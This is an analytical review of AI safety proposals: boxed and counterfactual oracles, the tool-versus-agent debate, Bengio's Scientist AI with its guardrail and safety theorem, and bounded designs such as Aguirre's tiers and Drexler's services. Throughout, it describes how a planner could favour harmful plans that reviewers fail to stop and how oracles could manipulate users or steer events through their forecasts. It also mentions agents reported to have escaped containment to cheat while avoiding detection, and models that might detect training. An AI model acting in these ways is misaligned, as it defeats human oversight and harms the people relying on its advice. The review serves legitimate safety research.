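Oracles are the easiest of these to confine. According to the comparison in *Superintelligence*, developers can apply every method of "boxing", which means sealing a system off from the world except for a narrow channel. The comparison also notes that a good oracle would give its operator great power and little protection against using it foolishly. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined various ways to control an oracle and found considerable challenges even in so narrow a design. One of them is that an answer can influence whoever reads it. *Safe Uses of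 AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argues that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users to gain more control over the world, and that a highly intelligent one might be very good at it.

A tool without goals would lack that motive, but Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that a powerful search inside a tool could still find dangerous solutions, or start to behave like an agent even though nobody planned it.

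### The cheapest way to end an epidemic

Suppose a health ministry asks a planner for the cheapest way to end an outbreak of a bacterial disease. The planner's scoring rule counts the outbreak as over after a month without a reported case. The planner returns four plans, cheapest first.

| Plan | Cost | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Close the testing laboratories | Saves $5 million | No reported cases from next week |
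| Do nothing | $0 | Outbreak ends in a year, after 30,000 deaths |
| Give everyone one dose of a cheap antibiotic | $20 million | Outbreak ends in two months, after 200 deaths |
| Find and treat patients and their contacts | $90 million | Outbreak ends in five months, after 900 deaths |

An agent with this scoring rule would close the laboratories. A human reviewer immediately rejects that plan, and rejects doing nothing once she sees the number of deaths. She then changes the rule to count actual infections and deaths. This example shows Karnofsky's proposal at its best. The planner's ranking of several options helps because she can compare them and see where the scoring went wrong.

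Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point in *Tools versus agents*, his reply to Karnofsky. He writes that even a list of monstrous plans is worth having, since people can use it to correct the system's picture of what they want. But he expects the list to be very long, with so many variations on each bad plan that good plans might not appear at all.

The antibiotic plan looks like a bargain, but a doctor on the review panel knows that giving an antibiotic to a whole population breeds resistant bacteria, which may kill people with other infections years later. The planner hasn't shown this risk because nobody has asked about other diseases. When she asks, it forecasts 4,000 extra deaths over ten years, and the ministry drops the plan. She catches the problem because doctors already knew about resistance. If the drug caused a delayed harm that no doctor had seen, she wouldn't know to ask about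 it, even if the planner had forecast it.

That leaves the plan to find and treat patients, which schedules 40,000 clinic visits. Nobody will read them all, so the panel checks 100 at random. If the schedule would harm patients at 400 of the visits, perhaps because the drug interacts badly with a medicine they already take, the panel has about a 63% chance of finding at least one of those visits. If it would harm them at only four, the chance is about 1%. Spot checks are good at finding common faults but are likely to miss rare ones, which can still be serious.

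Armstrong worries most that the planner's search will favor plans that pass review, including harmful ones. If the planner forecasts how people will react to each plan, it will give a low score to any plan they would abandon halfway, because that plan would never reach its goal. In his example, the planner would never propose killing people one after another, because the users would become suspicious and stop after the second death. It would instead propose plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. It would also favor plans that bring users back for more advice, since most plans go better with a superhuman planner's help.

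Designers can remove this pressure by scoring every plan as if people were certain to carry it out faithfully, even if they disliked it. Closing the laboratories then stays at the top of the first list, where the reviewer can see how bad it is. I think this is the most useful repair to Karnofsky's design, because a plan no longer scores higher for looking harmless. It doesn't help with a fault that happens to be hard to see, like the four bad visits.

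### What a summary leaves out

Real plans would rarely be as easy to understand as "close the testing laboratories". Armstrong expects something more like a series of research grants, emails to politicians and computer commands, with reviewers who depend on the planner to explain their combined effect. He thinks explaining this is nearly the whole problem.

If designers judge a summary by whether people later agree it was good, a plan that altered people's minds until they agreed would score very well. The designers could try to write down an objective standard instead, but anything they forgot to include, such as people's freedom to run their own lives, could suffer. They also can't just show people several summaries and ask which is best, because those people don't know what the summaries describe. Training on toy problems would help somewhat, but it wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries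 of plans that affect a whole society.

*Superintelligence 15* explains a related limit of previews. A preview is useful when the system has identified a feature of the outcome but is unsure whether the user would mind it. If the system is wrong about what the user cares about and has no indication of the error, it has no reason to point out the feature that would have changed the user's mind.

The best response is to rely less on summaries and ask questions whose answers people can check. *Superintelligence* suggests that even an untrustworthy oracle might supply answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. A proof in Lean is an ideal case. The ministry could ask which existing drug kills the bacterium, since a laboratory can test the answer in a dish.

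Yudkowsky's example of an answer that people would have to take on faith falls in between. An oracle outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer. A laboratory could check how the protein folds, but finding out whether it cures cancer would take years of trials. The ministry has no way to test in advance which national strategy will save the most lives over the next decade. It could consult several oracles, but their agreement would be weak evidence if they had all been trained on the same flawed data.

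Armstrong and O'Rourke propose another safeguard, a low-bandwidth oracle that can transmit only a small amount of information. If the ministry writes down eight strategies and the oracle may reply only with a number from 1 to 8, each answer contains three bits, too few for a persuasive speech or a hidden computer program. But the ministry has to think of the eight strategies itself, and it may have wanted a superhuman planner because its own ideas weren't good enough.

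### When people stop checking

All of this requires attentive reviewers, and a good planner makes it harder for them to stay attentive. Suppose the planner produces 1,000 plans, five of them harmful. The reviewers catch three of the harmful plans but also object to 20 of the 995 good ones, so only three of their 23 objections are right, or about one in eight. A minister who looks at this record will see a panel that slows everything down and is usually wrong. Cutting back on reviews will look sensible, even though the three plans it stopped might have killed thousands of people.

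Karnofsky himself suggested that a tool could gain more freedom to collect data as experience showed which steps of human review people could skip. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a daily human check would cause little delay if the system did vast amounts of work in between, but that work could become very slow if a person had to understand every internal decision. Rivals with less supervision would then have an advantage. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that agents would outcompete tools in the market for reasons like this, and that they would also be more intelligent.

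The ministry can reduce the problem by saving its reviewers' attention for decisions it couldn't reverse and letting routine orders for gloves and syringes go through. It can also mix known bad plans in with the real ones to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, but this would only test for the kinds of fault that someone already knows how to plant. A mechanical check such as Lean's doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it is better wherever one exists.

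### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Advice can also change the events it describes. A warning that hospitals will be full next week may persuade people to stay at home, and then the hospitals cope. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves in this way. The problem is self-fulfilling predictions, which cause the events they predict.

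Say the ministry asks an oracle for the probability that pharmacies will run out of the antibiotic this month. If the ministry publishes nothing, or publishes a low figure, the probability is 20%. If it publishes a very high figure, people rush to the pharmacies and the probability rises to 99%. A common way to score such a forecast is the squared error (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The two forecasts have these expected scores:

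- **Forecast of 20%:** 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16
- **Forecast of 99%:** 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.01

Each forecast is accurate once the ministry publishes it, so an oracle can cause a shortage without stating a false probability. An oracle that selects its answers for the best score will do this by forecasting a 99% chance of a shortage, because it can forecast a nearly certain event with less error.

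Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive. After the oracle records its forecast, a random device determines whether anyone sees it. Perhaps one time in 100, the device erases the forecast before anybody reads it, and the developers score the oracle's accuracy once the outcome is known. The other 99 times, people read the forecast and the oracle receives no score.

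The oracle therefore chooses *p* to minimize the expected value of (*p* − *y*)² *given that the forecast is erased*. Nobody reads an erased forecast, so *y* doesn't depend on *p* in those cases, and the best choice is 20%. Since the oracle can't tell in advance which forecasts the device will erase, it also gives 20% in the forecasts that people read.

The drawback is that the ministry gets no answer one time in 100. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variation in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so real users always get an answer.

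These forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them. That makes them useful as warnings, because the ministry learns what will happen if it doesn't respond. They are much less helpful for judging a plan that the ministry would adopt only after reading the forecast. The ministry could commit to a plan before asking for a forecast, but then someone other than the forecaster has to come up with the plan.

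The design also depends on the erased forecast staying secret, and it can fail when several oracles are in use. If five countries each have one and erase forecasts at different times, each oracle is still scored in a world where people read the other four. The oracles could learn to predict one another and settle on a forecast that comes true because they all make it. The countries could prevent this by erasing all five forecasts at the same moments, if they could coordinate. Scientist AI's designers instead address self-fulfilling predictions during training, by never rewarding the model for the effects of its answers.

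### How much safer is a tool?

Karnofsky thought that a tool would be much safer than an agent, while Armstrong thought it would be only slightly safer. They disagreed partly because they imagined different systems. Karnofsky had in mind software whose reasoning people could inspect, with a search that ignored how they would react to the results. Armstrong assumed a superintelligent planner that took those reactions into account and produced plans that were hard to understand. Karnofsky seems closer to the truth about the ministry's short list, since the reviewers rejected two terrible plans and a doctor caught a third. But Armstrong's pessimism is more convincing for a strategy that no group of experts could understand, because their approval would be worth little.

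The debate settled that taking away a system's power to act removes one way it can cause harm. A planner that can only display its results won't shut the laboratories itself. People can refuse its advice, but only as long as someone decides whether to act on it. Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that a trivial "master program" could query a tool for the best data to send over the internet, send it, and repeat. His example was a program meant to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop would probably turn the tool into a system that acts in the world.

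Advice can also cause harm through its content. A plan with a fatal flaw that nobody notices does the same damage whether civil servants or an AI agent carries it out. Developers still have to make the advice itself safe, and that depends heavily on whether the system chose its words because they were true or because of what people would do after reading them.

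## Can a predictor be trained to have no goals of its own?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers can train a system to choose its answers only because they are probably true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in February 2025. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented a mathematical argument for its safety in July 2026.

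### Where unwanted goals might come from

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and Bengio thinks either stage can give it goals that nobody chose. In the first, the model learns to continue text that people wrote, most of it for some purpose, such as selling a car or keeping a job. To predict that text, it has to learn how people with those purposes write, and it may then write that way itself.

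In the second stage, developers reward the answers that people like. Suppose users show the model weak business plans. If 80% of them approve of an encouraging answer and only 60% approve of a candid one, training will push the model toward encouragement, even though nobody asked for flattery.

Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified and may not be able to see in the system's answers. Flattery is a mild case. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes worse ones, including agents that escaped containment to cheat on a task while trying to avoid detection. It's easy to see how training on approval leads to flattery, but Bengio only hypothesizes that implicit agency also explains the serious incidents.

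The 2025 proposal divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", which are the actions open to a system. Scientist AI would have intelligence, very few affordances and no goals. Bengio and colleagues define a goal broadly, as any preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. For example, a program might estimate the chance that a scan shows a tumor, when 40% of similar scans do. If training penalizes errors in both directions equally, the program's best answer is 40%. If the developers give tumors double weight to miss fewer of them, its best answer becomes 57%. That preference is sensible, but a doctor can no longer read the program's answer as the probability of a tumor.

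In the 2025 version, a "world model" would generate theories about what caused the observed data, and an "inference machine" would weigh all the theories that fit to give the probability of any answer to any question. Training would have a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the right probabilities. That would reverse the usual pattern with agents, which can do more damage as they become more capable.

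Bengio and his co-authors also planned to fine-tune an existing model to estimate the risks of other AI systems' actions, which would be quicker. In the long run they want to train a new system from scratch, because an existing model would keep the habits it learned by imitating people. The 2026 paper describes this new system in much more detail.

### Separating what is true from what people say

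Before training starts, software rewrites the raw text in a step called contextualization. It marks each record as either a fact or a "communication act". Facts are direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and the date. If a flat-earth website published the claim that the Earth is accelerating upward in 2025, the software records only that the website made this claim that year, which is true even though the claim is false.

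The predictor, written *Q*, learns from these records to estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which *Q* might assign a probability of 0.05. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summarizes the change as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

*Q* should give a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. Suppose a drug company announces that its new compound works. About 10% of similar compounds work. Companies announce success for 90% of the compounds that work and, because they are optimistic, for 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 compounds, 100 work, and companies announce success for 90 of them. They also announce success for 270 of the 900 that fail. The announcement therefore raises the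 probability that the compound works from 10% to 90/360, or 25%.

Next, an independent laboratory tests the compound. Its test passes 80% of the compounds that work and 10% of those that don't. Of the 360 announced compounds, 72 that work and 27 that don't would pass. If this compound passes, the probability that it works rises to 72/99, or about 73%.

A model trained to imitate the same announcements would learn how companies describe their compounds. It could write a convincing press release without keeping track of which compounds work. If ten websites copied the announcement word for word, the imitator would have ten more examples of text praising the compound. The copies shouldn't change the 25%, since the websites would have copied the announcement whether or not it was true.

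*Q* has to do this for every statement at once. The authors write its target as

*Pₙ*(·) = *P*₀(· | *Dₙ*),

where *P*₀ is the prior, or the probabilities before seeing any data, and *Dₙ* is the dataset of *n* records. They call a predictor honest if it aims at *Pₙ* and nothing else. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If companies really announce success for 60% of their failures, and the data wrongly suggest 30%, *Q* will honestly report 25% after the announcement when the right figure is 14%.

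The 2026 paper lists what a method for rewriting the data must achieve, but no such method exists yet. Mistakes could be serious. If the software recorded the company's announcement as a measurement, *Q* would learn that the compound certainly works. The paper proposes reducing this risk by treating ordinary sources as communication acts by default and checking for suspicious records. Somebody still has to build software that can do this for most of the world's text.

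### Explaining the records

Outside science and mathematics, *Q* will rarely see a statement recorded as fact. A second trained model, the Explainer, helps it learn about facts that nobody recorded by proposing unobserved statements that could explain a record or help answer a question. *Q* then estimates how likely each statement is. Whenever somebody claims X, one of the proposals must be that X is true. Training favors probabilities that explain the records as a whole.

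For the compound that passed its test, the Explainer might propose two causes: the compound slows the enzyme (73% probability), or it only dims the glow that the test measures (27%). A chemist asks whether the compound will pass another test that doesn't use the glow. If 90% of the compounds that slow the enzyme would pass, as would 5% of those that only dim the glow, the probability that it will pass is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.05, or about 67%. She can also read the two explanations behind the number. *Q* can answer without the Explainer, which is faster but makes inconsistent answers more likely.

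Bengio and his co-authors expect facts to dominate these explanations because one fact can explain many records. If the compound works, that explains the laboratory's result, the company's later trials and a rival's hurry to copy it, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. This expectation is reasonable in chemistry, but it looks riskier for contested questions in history or politics, where there are few measurements and the people making the claims also supply most of the evidence.

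The paper treats it as an assumption to test. For instance, researchers could ask *Q* about the same claim in several languages, or check whether *Q* distinguishes "X is true" from "an expert said X".

### Withholding dangerous answers

*Q* answers every question, including dangerous ones, so the scaffold around it decides what to release. The designers first name a harmful event, *H*. For each answer, the scaffold asks *Q* how likely *H* is if the user sees the answer and how likely it is if the user doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a set threshold, *α*, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.)

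In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. *Q* estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without an answer, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, a rise of 3.7 in log-odds. The scaffold would withhold the answer under any sensible threshold.

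The guardrail does encode a preference about consequences, since it blocks answers because of them. The paper treats this as acceptable because the preference is written in ordinary code that people can read and audit, while *Q* only supplies the probabilities.

However, a limit on each answer doesn't limit the total. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the total increase would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The safety argument must therefore separately assume that the guardrail would keep the whole series of answers safe if *Q* matched *Pₙ* exactly. It also assumes that silence is the cautious choice, which is true when someone asks for a toxin recipe but may not be when a doctor needs an answer during an emergency.

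### Training without a stake in the result

The design should keep goals out of *Q* through consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards or selects a model for the real-world effects of its answers. LawZero compares a self-fulfilling forecast to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly on purpose.

*Q*'s training removes the reward for doing this. The developers fix the dataset before training starts and score *Q* only on how well its probabilities fit that dataset. They may not reward, rank or select versions of *Q* because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing their answers. This rules out some steps that look harmless, such as saving five versions of *Q*, trying them all for a month and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts. If one version's forecasts tended to fulfill themselves, that version would have an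 advantage, so the company would be selecting for steering events without meaning to.

The developers can still record what happened after an answer and add it to the dataset for a later training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence. *Q* can also forecast the effects of its own answers, as the guardrail requires, without being rewarded for causing them.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Take two futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Swapping their labels everywhere shouldn't change how training proceeds. If *σ* is such a swap and *ν* is the training process, the condition is

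*ν*(*σQₜ* | *σQₜ*₋₁) = *ν*(*Qₜ* | *Qₜ*₋₁).

The probability of going from one version of *Q* to the next stays the same after the swap, so training does not favor either future.

The paper's example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, in a direction that published forecasts can influence. A predictor with a goal could use its forecasts to steer the number toward 5 from either side. The symmetry prevents this, because any pull toward 5 must come with an equal pull toward −5.

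It could still push the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many equally likely counterparts an outcome has, which the authors call a critical caveat that they haven't analyzed. Many dangerous outcomes, such as an AI system's escape from human oversight, have no obvious counterpart. The formal condition is also hard to check by observing a model's behavior, and exactly how it relates to the plain rule about rewards is still an open question. For now, the plain rule is more useful because developers can at least inspect their own training code for forbidden rewards.

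### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Even if nothing in training rewards harm, it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

*νₜ*{*Q* is dangerous} ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

The left side is the probability that *Q* is dangerous at step *t* of its training. *Q* is dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than an agreed limit compared with never answering any question.

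The right side is defined by sorting all possible predictors into "loss bands", groups with about the same overall training error. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

Say that *R*_shell is 10⁻¹², so that at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and that training can make dangerous predictors up to 1,000 times more common. The bound is then 10⁻¹² × 10³ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The result depends heavily on *C*_bad:

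| *R*_shell | *C*_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10³ | One in a billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹¹ | 10% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 100%, which excludes nothing |

The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous share after training is at most *C*_bad times the share before, and the share before is at most *R*_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit for all predictors together. The theorem is hard to dispute, but the limit's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small.

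The authors expect *R*_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, *Q* is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot badly harm 100 users, *Q* might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

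According to the paper, the theorem doesn't assume independence and the figure only gives a sense of scale. But the figure could be misleading even about scale, because one mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 held that belief, the dangerous share would be about 1%.

In their view, *C*_bad should be small because consequence invariance leaves training with no signal that points toward dangerous predictors. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that training does respond to. Training is very good at finding rare networks. Networks that can forecast the weather are surely much rarer than one in a trillion among random ones, yet developers find them routinely. Loss bands deal with part of this problem by comparing only predictors with similar errors, but that doesn't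 show that training is equally likely to reach the safe and the dangerous members of a band.

Bengio and colleagues haven't measured either number, and they write that neither can be computed directly in practice. Sampling random networks wouldn't help much, because almost none predict well and the bands that matter most would be empty. They instead suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that *R*_shell is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. Researchers could also test whether any information available to the training process predicts which models are dangerous, which would suggest a large *C*_bad.

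For readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small, the paper also gives an argument that doesn't depend on it. With enough computing power, *Q* approaches *Pₙ*, so if the guardrail would be adequate with *Pₙ*, the system becomes safe too. However, real training never quite reaches this limit.

The nonprofit LawZero concludes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is a fair description of the training objective, which penalizes harmful lies along with other errors. But it's too strong for the whole system, because a cautious guardrail will also withhold some useful, harmless answers.

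### Hidden planners and unreported beliefs

A network trained only to predict might still develop a planner inside it. For example, it might learn to search for good moves in order to forecast chess games, and that search might later serve some other goal. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an essay about predictors in general, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to choose its outputs for their effects, because systems that do this are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objects that the essay imagines an agent locked in a box and told to predict, whereas developers fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate.

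Bengio and his co-authors reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. A hidden planner would still have to understate the risk on many related questions to get a harmful plan past the guardrail, and training penalizes those errors. *Q* also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to coordinate.

This reply works well against a planner that lies often, but one that lied on only 10,000 questions out of a trillion would barely change the average error. The argument therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about safety, which developers must be able to identify. And if accurate predictors usually contained planners with aims of their own, the dangerous share could be large in the very bands that training aims for. *R*_shell would then also be large, and the bound would provide little assurance.

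A related problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", is how to get a model to report what it has worked out. *Q* might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "a well-informed person would say X". The two readings give the same answer wherever well-informed people are right, which covers most cases anyone can check. They differ where those people are wrong, which is where a superhuman predictor would be most valuable.

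The paper answers that a statement's meaning also has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and everything else in the data, so a wrong reading should cause errors somewhere. The Explainer must put its reasons into words, and *Q*'s final answer depends on the probabilities of those reasons, which makes it harder to attach a pleasant but irrelevant explanation. The paper concedes that this is only a partial solution, since a network could hold information that never appears in the Explainer's sentences. It then falls back on the bound again, arguing that unreported beliefs are dangerous only if they lead to a coordinated pattern of false answers about harm.

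### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scientist AI handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently from the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Q* treats the release of an answer as an event with effects of its own. If *q* is the published forecast of event *y* in situation *x*, it should satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*)),

where "do(*Q̃* = *q*)" means that the scaffold publishes *q*. In other words, *Q* should still give the same probability after accounting for everyone who reads it.

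In the earlier antibiotic shortage example, forecasts of 20% and 99% both pass this test, because publishing either one makes it accurate. *Q* isn't rewarded for favoring the 99%, since nobody scores it on what happens next. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, which could be to publish the forecast that leads to less harm.

Some questions have no consistent answer because publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose people ignore any forecast below 50% that hospitals will fill up, and the hospitals then have an 80% chance of filling up. If the forecast is 50% or more, people stay at home and the chance falls to 10%. No published number can be right. The scaffold may then choose the number closest to the resulting probability, which is just under 50% and still about 30 points too low. Withholding the forecast or explaining both possibilities would be more useful to a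 hospital manager.

### Too many theories to weigh

Nobody can calculate *Pₙ* exactly, so real predictors will always be approximations. Just 300 yes-or-no statements have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of answers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and *Q* has to handle a vastly larger set.

The main concern is that the predictor will be confident without good reason. By one of the paper's standards, *Q* fails if it gives a probability above 95% when *Pₙ* is below 90%, or makes the same mistake at the low end. The paper shows that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, provided that *Q* converges to *Pₙ* on the questions people ask. Until then, the scaffold can leave a wide safety margin and withhold answers when *Q* is unsure.

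They add that a shortage of computing power makes *Q* less accurate but doesn't give it an incentive to steer the world. That is right as far as rewards go, but a guardrail that underestimates a risk by mistake can still let the harm through, and the convergence result doesn't establish how much computing power would prevent this.

### Can it learn causes without acting?

Critics outside LawZero have also questioned whether a system that never acts can learn what causes what. If doctors give a useless drug mainly to patients with mild illnesses, patients who take it will recover more often than those who don't. The patients' records alone can't show whether the drug helped.

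But *Q*'s dataset would also contain the results of randomized trials, in which researchers decided by chance who got the drug, so *Q* could learn from experiments without performing any. It could also use the order of events, since causes come before their effects. A new drug would still need a new trial. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system's probabilities to design experiments, so that it could identify the trial that would reduce uncertainty the most, which people or other software could then run. The criticism is therefore stronger as a point about speed than as proof that the design can't work.

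Another criticism is that honest answers can include dangerous plans. If the surest way to cure a cancer were to build a powerful agent to work on it, *Q* might correctly give that plan a high chance of success. The guardrail might block the answer, but only if the designers' definition of *H* covered the danger and *Q* detected it.

### What the safety argument leaves out

The 2026 paper covers only the danger that *Q* itself develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm. The guardrail might stop an ordinary user from getting help with a toxin, but someone who controls the system can turn the guardrail off.

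The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes. The theorem measures danger by the probabilities in *Pₙ*, the best estimate from the available data. If a new chemical is deadly but nothing in the data suggests it, *Pₙ* will rate it as fairly safe. A predictor that gives the same estimate will count as safe under the theorem, even though people may die after following its advice. The argument also excludes data designed to mislead *Q* and groups of predictors that influence one another.

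The most important omission for substitution is the safety of agents built on top of *Q*. In Scientist AI, any action is taken by the scaffold, which might search the web, run programs or call on a separate agent while *Q* checks the risks. The paper acknowledges that such a system can be an agent even if *Q* is not. The system would need its own safety argument, which the paper leaves to future work.

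### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic profile from November 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

The 2026 paper proposes several experiments on Scientist AI but reports none. LawZero has published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use one of these disturbances during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognize when it is being trained. That would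 be a problem for anyone who relies on testing, but the experiments don't show whether a predictor without goals is possible.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant reports that Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a guardrail for existing models, possibly followed by an entirely new model. In Sandbrink's terms, such a guardrail is a safety technology and not a substitute, because the agent still does the work.

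LawZero also describes agentic extensions of the predictor as part of its current research, so it's hard to regard the predictor alone as a full substitute for agents. If *Q* works as its developers hope, it could replace an agent wherever the user wants an answer, such as a forecast or an estimate of whether a compound is toxic. But a user who wants half a million lines of code rewritten needs a system that acts. For that, LawZero could offer an agent with *Q* as its guardrail, but the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover that combination.

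## Can an AI that acts be bounded tightly enough to be safe?

Bounded designs let an AI system act but limit which abilities it combines, how broad its task is, how hard it searches for the best option, how far ahead it is trained to optimize, or what it may do without a proof of safety.

The drug company's agent described earlier is a useful test case for limits. It favored compounds that dim the test's glow without slowing the enzyme. A good limit would prevent this behavior, and more dangerous versions of it in a more capable agent, while leaving the agent worth using.

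### Two strong properties out of three

In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre locates the worst danger in the combination of three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, handles tasks that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
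- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre's rules become stricter as a system combines more of three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality. AlphaFold has only intelligence, and GPT-4, a language model from 2023, has only generality. A "safety case" here is a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

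| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
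| 4 | Above a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre wants to keep the "gates" closed to systems that have all three at full strength, meaning at or above the level of top experts in nearly all mental work. Tier 3 makes a narrow exception for a developer who can guarantee that such a system is safe and controllable.

Since regulation takes years, he would start with liability. The developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive would fall under the ordinary rules, which require fault. He expects most companies to avoid the dangerous combination once their own leaders are at risk.

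The drug company's agent is autonomous and expert but narrow, so it would fall in tier 2. The company could run it after registration and an audit. The test would do nothing about the glow problem unless an auditor happened to find it.

The main weakness of the test is that the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that pushing one very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. His definition covers this by counting any system that someone could easily make autonomous, so a strong general oracle belongs in tier 3 as soon as a suitable scaffold is available. The Claude agents that rewrote Bun and formalized Fermat's Last Theorem worked for days with little direction, so they arguably have all three properties already. If so, a rule Aguirre wrote mainly for future systems would now cover products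 on sale.

The cap on computing power is a backstop that doesn't depend on these definitions. Aguirre sets it at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training, ten to a hundred times what developers used for the leading models of early 2025. But as methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computation. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, developers could stay under the cap after five years and still match a model that would take almost 100 times as much computation today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

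### Many narrow services

Aguirre also suggests building broad systems out of narrow parts that people can monitor. Eric Drexler had worked out a version of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each do one kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Some of the services develop new ones, so a company that needs something no existing service does can have one built. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence". With such development, the whole collection can do nearly anything, although no single system in it can.

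The limit applies to each service's task, not its knowledge. A translation service may need to know a great deal about medicine, law and gossip to translate well, but it still only translates. Drexler allows for agents as one kind of product among many, but he thinks people can do without them while AI continues to advance.

The drug company could replace its agent with five services, one each to propose a pocket, score compounds, place orders, schedule the robot and interpret the readings. But five services connected in a loop may behave like the agent they replaced. If the scoring service learns from the latest readings and the ordering service buys whatever scores highest, then after a few rounds the loop will be buying compounds that dim the glow. The loop selects for good readings over many rounds, even though none of the five services was built to pursue them.

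Drexler replies that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent that maximizes one goal, even if each service could be described as a small agent with its own goal. The services have different tasks, and people can see and restrict what passes between them, and can have them compete and check each other's work. He argues that collusion between such systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

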